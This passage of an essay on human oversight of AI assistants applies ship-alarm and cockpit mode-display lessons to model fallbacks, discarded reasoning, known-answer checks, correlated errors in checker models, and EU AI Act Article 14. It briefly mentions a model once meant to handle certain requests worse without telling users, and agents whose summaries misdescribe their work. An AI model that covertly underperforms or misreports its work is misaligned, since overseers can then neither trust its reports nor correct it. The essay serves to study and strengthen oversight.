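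A companion letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association, covered the format marine instruments use to exchange data. The format had no code for a GPS receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so the receiver kept identifying itself as a GPS. The NTSB asked for an explicit code. Any display, including a program that shows an AI model's answers, can show only the modes that its data format can express.

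The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, ranks alerts by urgency into four priorities in *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010).

| Priority | Condition | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or the ship | Set by a separate code |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action | Sound and flashing message until someone acknowledges it |
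| Warning | Not yet hazardous, but could become so | Brief sound and flashing message, which repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes |
| Caution | Out of the ordinary | Steady message that needs no acknowledgement |

Each situation should produce only one alert where feasible. An acknowledged alarm stays on the display until the condition ends, and the crew can look up when each past alert began, was acknowledged and ended.

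The ranking is harder to apply than it looks in the table. IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) says that a warning does not require immediate attention, but the standards adopted the following year say it does.

### What an AI assistant would have to disclose

Applied to an AI assistant, these rules suggest five things an overseer should be able to find out:

1. which model wrote the answer
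2. how much it reasoned
3. what the service removed from its context
4. which restriction affected the answer
5. what has changed since the user's last session

Anthropic's API, which other programs use to call its models, now reports much of this. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, every response names the model that produced it. If a safety classifier declines a request and another model answers, a marker in the response names both models and usually gives the category of the refusal. One category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models. Claude Fable 5 was originally meant to handle these requests worse without telling the user. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in this category, although it had warned that making the limits visible might produce more.

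A program can still display this information badly. After a fallback, the service may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses name the right model but carry no marker, because no model declined those requests. A program that checked only for the marker would announce the change once and then show nothing while the second model kept answering, much as the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* chirped for one second. If the switch happens partway through a streamed answer, the start of the response names the original model, so the program has to check later in the stream for the new one.

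A fallback can also change the information available to the model. Some Claude models cannot read reasoning from others, so the API drops that reasoning when the conversation moves to them. Anthropic has a test feature that reports the dropped blocks. A separate field, documented for programmers, gives the number of turns whose reasoning the service has cleared.

Effort is harder to report, because with adaptive thinking the model determines how much it reasons. In the conversations bcherny examined, where the model invented facts without reasoning, every request was set to high effort. The effort setting is therefore like a switch position, which the aviation rule does not accept as an indication. A better display would show how much the model reasoned on each turn.

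| What the overseer needs to know | What Anthropic's API provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name on each response | A marker on every turn after a fallback |
| Effort | Reasoning summaries, if the developer requests them | The amount of reasoning the task needed |
| Removed context | Counts of cleared reasoning turns and tokens | What the loss means for the task |
| Restriction | Refusal category | A category for every refusal |
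| Changes since last time | Nothing in these fields, which each describe one response | A comparison with the user's last session |

Developers receive these fields, but users of a finished product see only what its designers choose to display. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each answer.

OpenAI's products disclose some of the same things less consistently, though the company's newer guidance describes notices for requests that need extra safety checks. ChatGPT shows the model name on request and GitHub's programming assistant shows it on hover, but neither would satisfy a rule like the one for cockpits.

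Changes over time are the largest gap in what overseers are shown. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised to test every change to the program's standing instructions on each model, introduce risky changes gradually, and explain product decisions on social media and GitHub. These steps may prevent some faults, but users would still have to work out whether a publicly announced change affected their own session.

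### A display for a resumed session

The fault that discarded Claude's reasoning after an idle hour shows how specific a display has to be. Suppose a programmer has 12 exchanges with the agent, each with one block of reasoning, and then takes an hour for lunch. When the programmer returns, the software should remove all but the latest block once, then keep every new block. Because of the fault, it instead keeps only the latest block on every request.

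| Request after lunch | Blocks kept, as designed | Blocks kept with the fault | Blocks removed with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 10th | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The model's name and the effort setting would have been correct throughout. The conversation on the programmer's computer would probably have looked complete too, because Anthropic says it edits the context on its own servers while the user's program keeps the full history.

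A notice reading "older reasoning removed to save tokens" would have been accurate on the first request, when the faulty software did what its designers intended. If the notice appeared only once, it would have hidden the fault, because the programmer would have had a harmless explanation for any forgetfulness. The growing number of removed blocks was the sign of trouble. By the third request, a useful message would have been something like "The agent has lost its reasoning from 13 earlier turns, including one since you came back. It may not know why it made its recent edits. Start a new session or restate your decisions."

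The count also has to come from the service that clears the reasoning, which can count the blocks it removes. The program that requested the clearing was the faulty part, so a display based on what that program was meant to do would have reported one clearing. Anthropic's documentation now describes a count of removed blocks for the same clearing function that Claude Code used.

Few programmers would know that the right number was 11, not 13. Software could check for them that the number of removed blocks does not rise after the first request. It could also report any rise to Anthropic.

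### Would more indicators help or distract?

An obvious objection is that overseers already ignore much of what they see. Alarms on ships are a severe example. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships met a recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour, and that there were 4,691 alarms in the worst ten minutes. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them and sometimes physically bypassed the circuits.

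One fault can also set off many alarms. The Nautical Institute's *Clearing the confusion* gives the example of satellite jamming, which affects every instrument that needs a position or the time. The IMO's standards for bridge alerts were meant to reduce such confusion, but they may not have gone far enough. The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA, 2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alerts rejected the bridge standards as a model and concluded that a better approach was needed.

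The objection is a good reason not to show all five items beside every answer. An assistant could keep a full record for anyone who wants it and interrupt the user only for changes that matter. If a user's instruction not to delete anything had dropped out of the context just before a deletion, the harness could stop the agent and raise an alarm. A switch to a weaker model might trigger a warning that repeats if the user ignores it, and a lower effort setting might trigger a caution. A routine update with no measured effect would go only into the record. If a fallback changes both the model and its context, the user should get one message covering both changes.

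If a display shows nothing when nothing has changed, overseers can't tell whether all is well or the detector is broken. The display therefore needs to show "nothing has changed" and "no information" differently.

Removing useless alarms can help as much as ranking the rest. In a pilot project on a cruise ship, engineers cut the number of alarms by almost half in six months, mainly by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valve installations and adjusting systems. Across the ships in the study, dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could have removed nearly 40% of the total. The equivalent for AI assistants would be to find the few checks that cause most of the false alarms and fix those first.

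### Checks that do not rely on the assistant

Even a good display shows only what its designers thought to measure, but an overseer can also test the work directly. Such a test is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the system that did the work.

Overseers could mix tasks with known answers into the assistant's work. Suppose an overseer adds ten such tasks each day and the assistant normally gets them all right. If a fault spoils one task in five, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it spoils one in a hundred, the chance is 10%. The tasks also have to pass through the part that might be faulty. For example, a test for the resumed-session fault would have had to wait more than an hour between messages.

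If the overseer asks after the break why an earlier edit was made, the agent can invent a plausible reason by looking at the code, and Anthropic's classifiers may block a request to repeat its reasoning word for word. A better test would be a task in which the obvious approach is wrong for a reason the agent has to work out. The overseer can then see whether the agent goes back to that approach after the break.

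*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes how crews on ordinary flights record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with figures calculated before departure. Similarly, someone supervising a coding agent could write down beforehand which files should change and how many tests should run, then compare this with what happened. This check would not depend on the agent's closing summary, which might convincingly describe a different job.

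External sources are useful for checking factual claims if the overseer, not the assistant, chooses them. For code, tests run where the assistant cannot edit them are better evidence than its report that the tests passed, although they cover only the behaviour someone thought to test.

### A second model with the same blind spots

A second model can check work that would take a person hours to read. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5).

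| Out of 1,000 answers | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both right | 810 | 850 |

If the two models' errors overlap, the second model answers correctly on only 50 of the first model's 100 mistakes, compared with 90 if the errors are independent. The pair with overlapping errors may still look more reliable, because there are fewer cases in which one model is right and the other wrong. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of quality would then trust the worse pair more.

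*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. At 60%, 30 of the 50 shared errors in the table would go unnoticed, and the other 20 would show up as disagreements.

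Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, so choosing a checker from another company should help. But Kim and colleagues also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Both studies relied largely on benchmark questions and on models that are now old, so their rates may not apply to today's agents reviewing long pieces of work.

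After the resumed-session fault, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This is a single case, but it shows that a newer model from the same company can catch a bug that other reviews missed. It also suggests giving the checker the original instructions and files instead of the first model's account of them.

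People's errors can overlap with a program's too. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, human testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people as well.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and override or stop it. The design also has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

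The article calls for the ability to notice a silent shift but, unlike the aviation rule, does not list the states that a system must indicate. A developer could satisfy a general duty to support monitoring with a log that nobody reads. But a fixed list might suit an autopilot better than a language model, whose states often have no names.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the article usually requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If both see the same misleading image and confidence score, the second confirmation may add less than intended.

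Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general-purpose assistant is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, so many people who use one at work will get no protection from the article.

### Aviation's lessons for clinical AI

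Ong and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, apply aviation's experience to AI in medicine. They propose that doctors practise regularly without AI, that trainees learn basic skills before they use it, and that medical schools teach its limits. Doctors would also train in simulations where the AI fails, and would learn enough about how it works to know when to stop using it.

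Unaided practice could help detect silent shifts as well as preserve skills. If a hospital sets aside some cases for doctors to assess alone, it has a baseline for both the doctors and the AI. A change in how often they agree would prompt someone to investigate whether the doctors or the AI had changed. The hospital would still need confirmed diagnoses to tell, and if the AI is better than the doctors, patients in the unaided cases might receive worse care.

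Part of the evidence for such practice comes from a study of colonoscopy. Endoscopists who regularly used AI became worse at finding precancerous growths without it, and their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed.

Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing are supposed to switch to simpler automation, or fly by hand, until they understand it again. Someone using a coding agent could similarly go from letting it run alone to approving its plans, and then to making the edits themselves. This would limit the damage from a shift before anyone had diagnosed it, although the user would first have to notice that they were confused.

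Ong and colleagues also note that an automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond them. They consider it an open question whether generative AI can be built to work within equally clear limits.

### Which ideas have been tried on users?

The best evidence comes from cockpit simulators, where pilots detected more mode changes when alerted by vibrations or signals at the edge of their vision. The evidence for ship alarms is less direct. The cruise ship project counted alarms, and fewer alarms should make the important ones easier to notice, but the published figures don't show whether the crew missed fewer real problems.

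The proposals for clinical AI come from a perspective article that includes no experiment. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests having AI systems monitor people's work, as a spelling checker does, rather than having people monitor the AI. It also suggests that designers look for signs of automation bias in usage data. It did not test either idea.

Claude Code's effort notices are the closest thing to a trial of a mode display for an AI assistant. Most users stayed on the lower default after the notices appeared, but Anthropic had no comparison group and did not report how many users read or understood them. A proper trial would change the setting for some users without telling them, vary the notice, and record who noticed the change, who could explain its effect on their work, and who acted.
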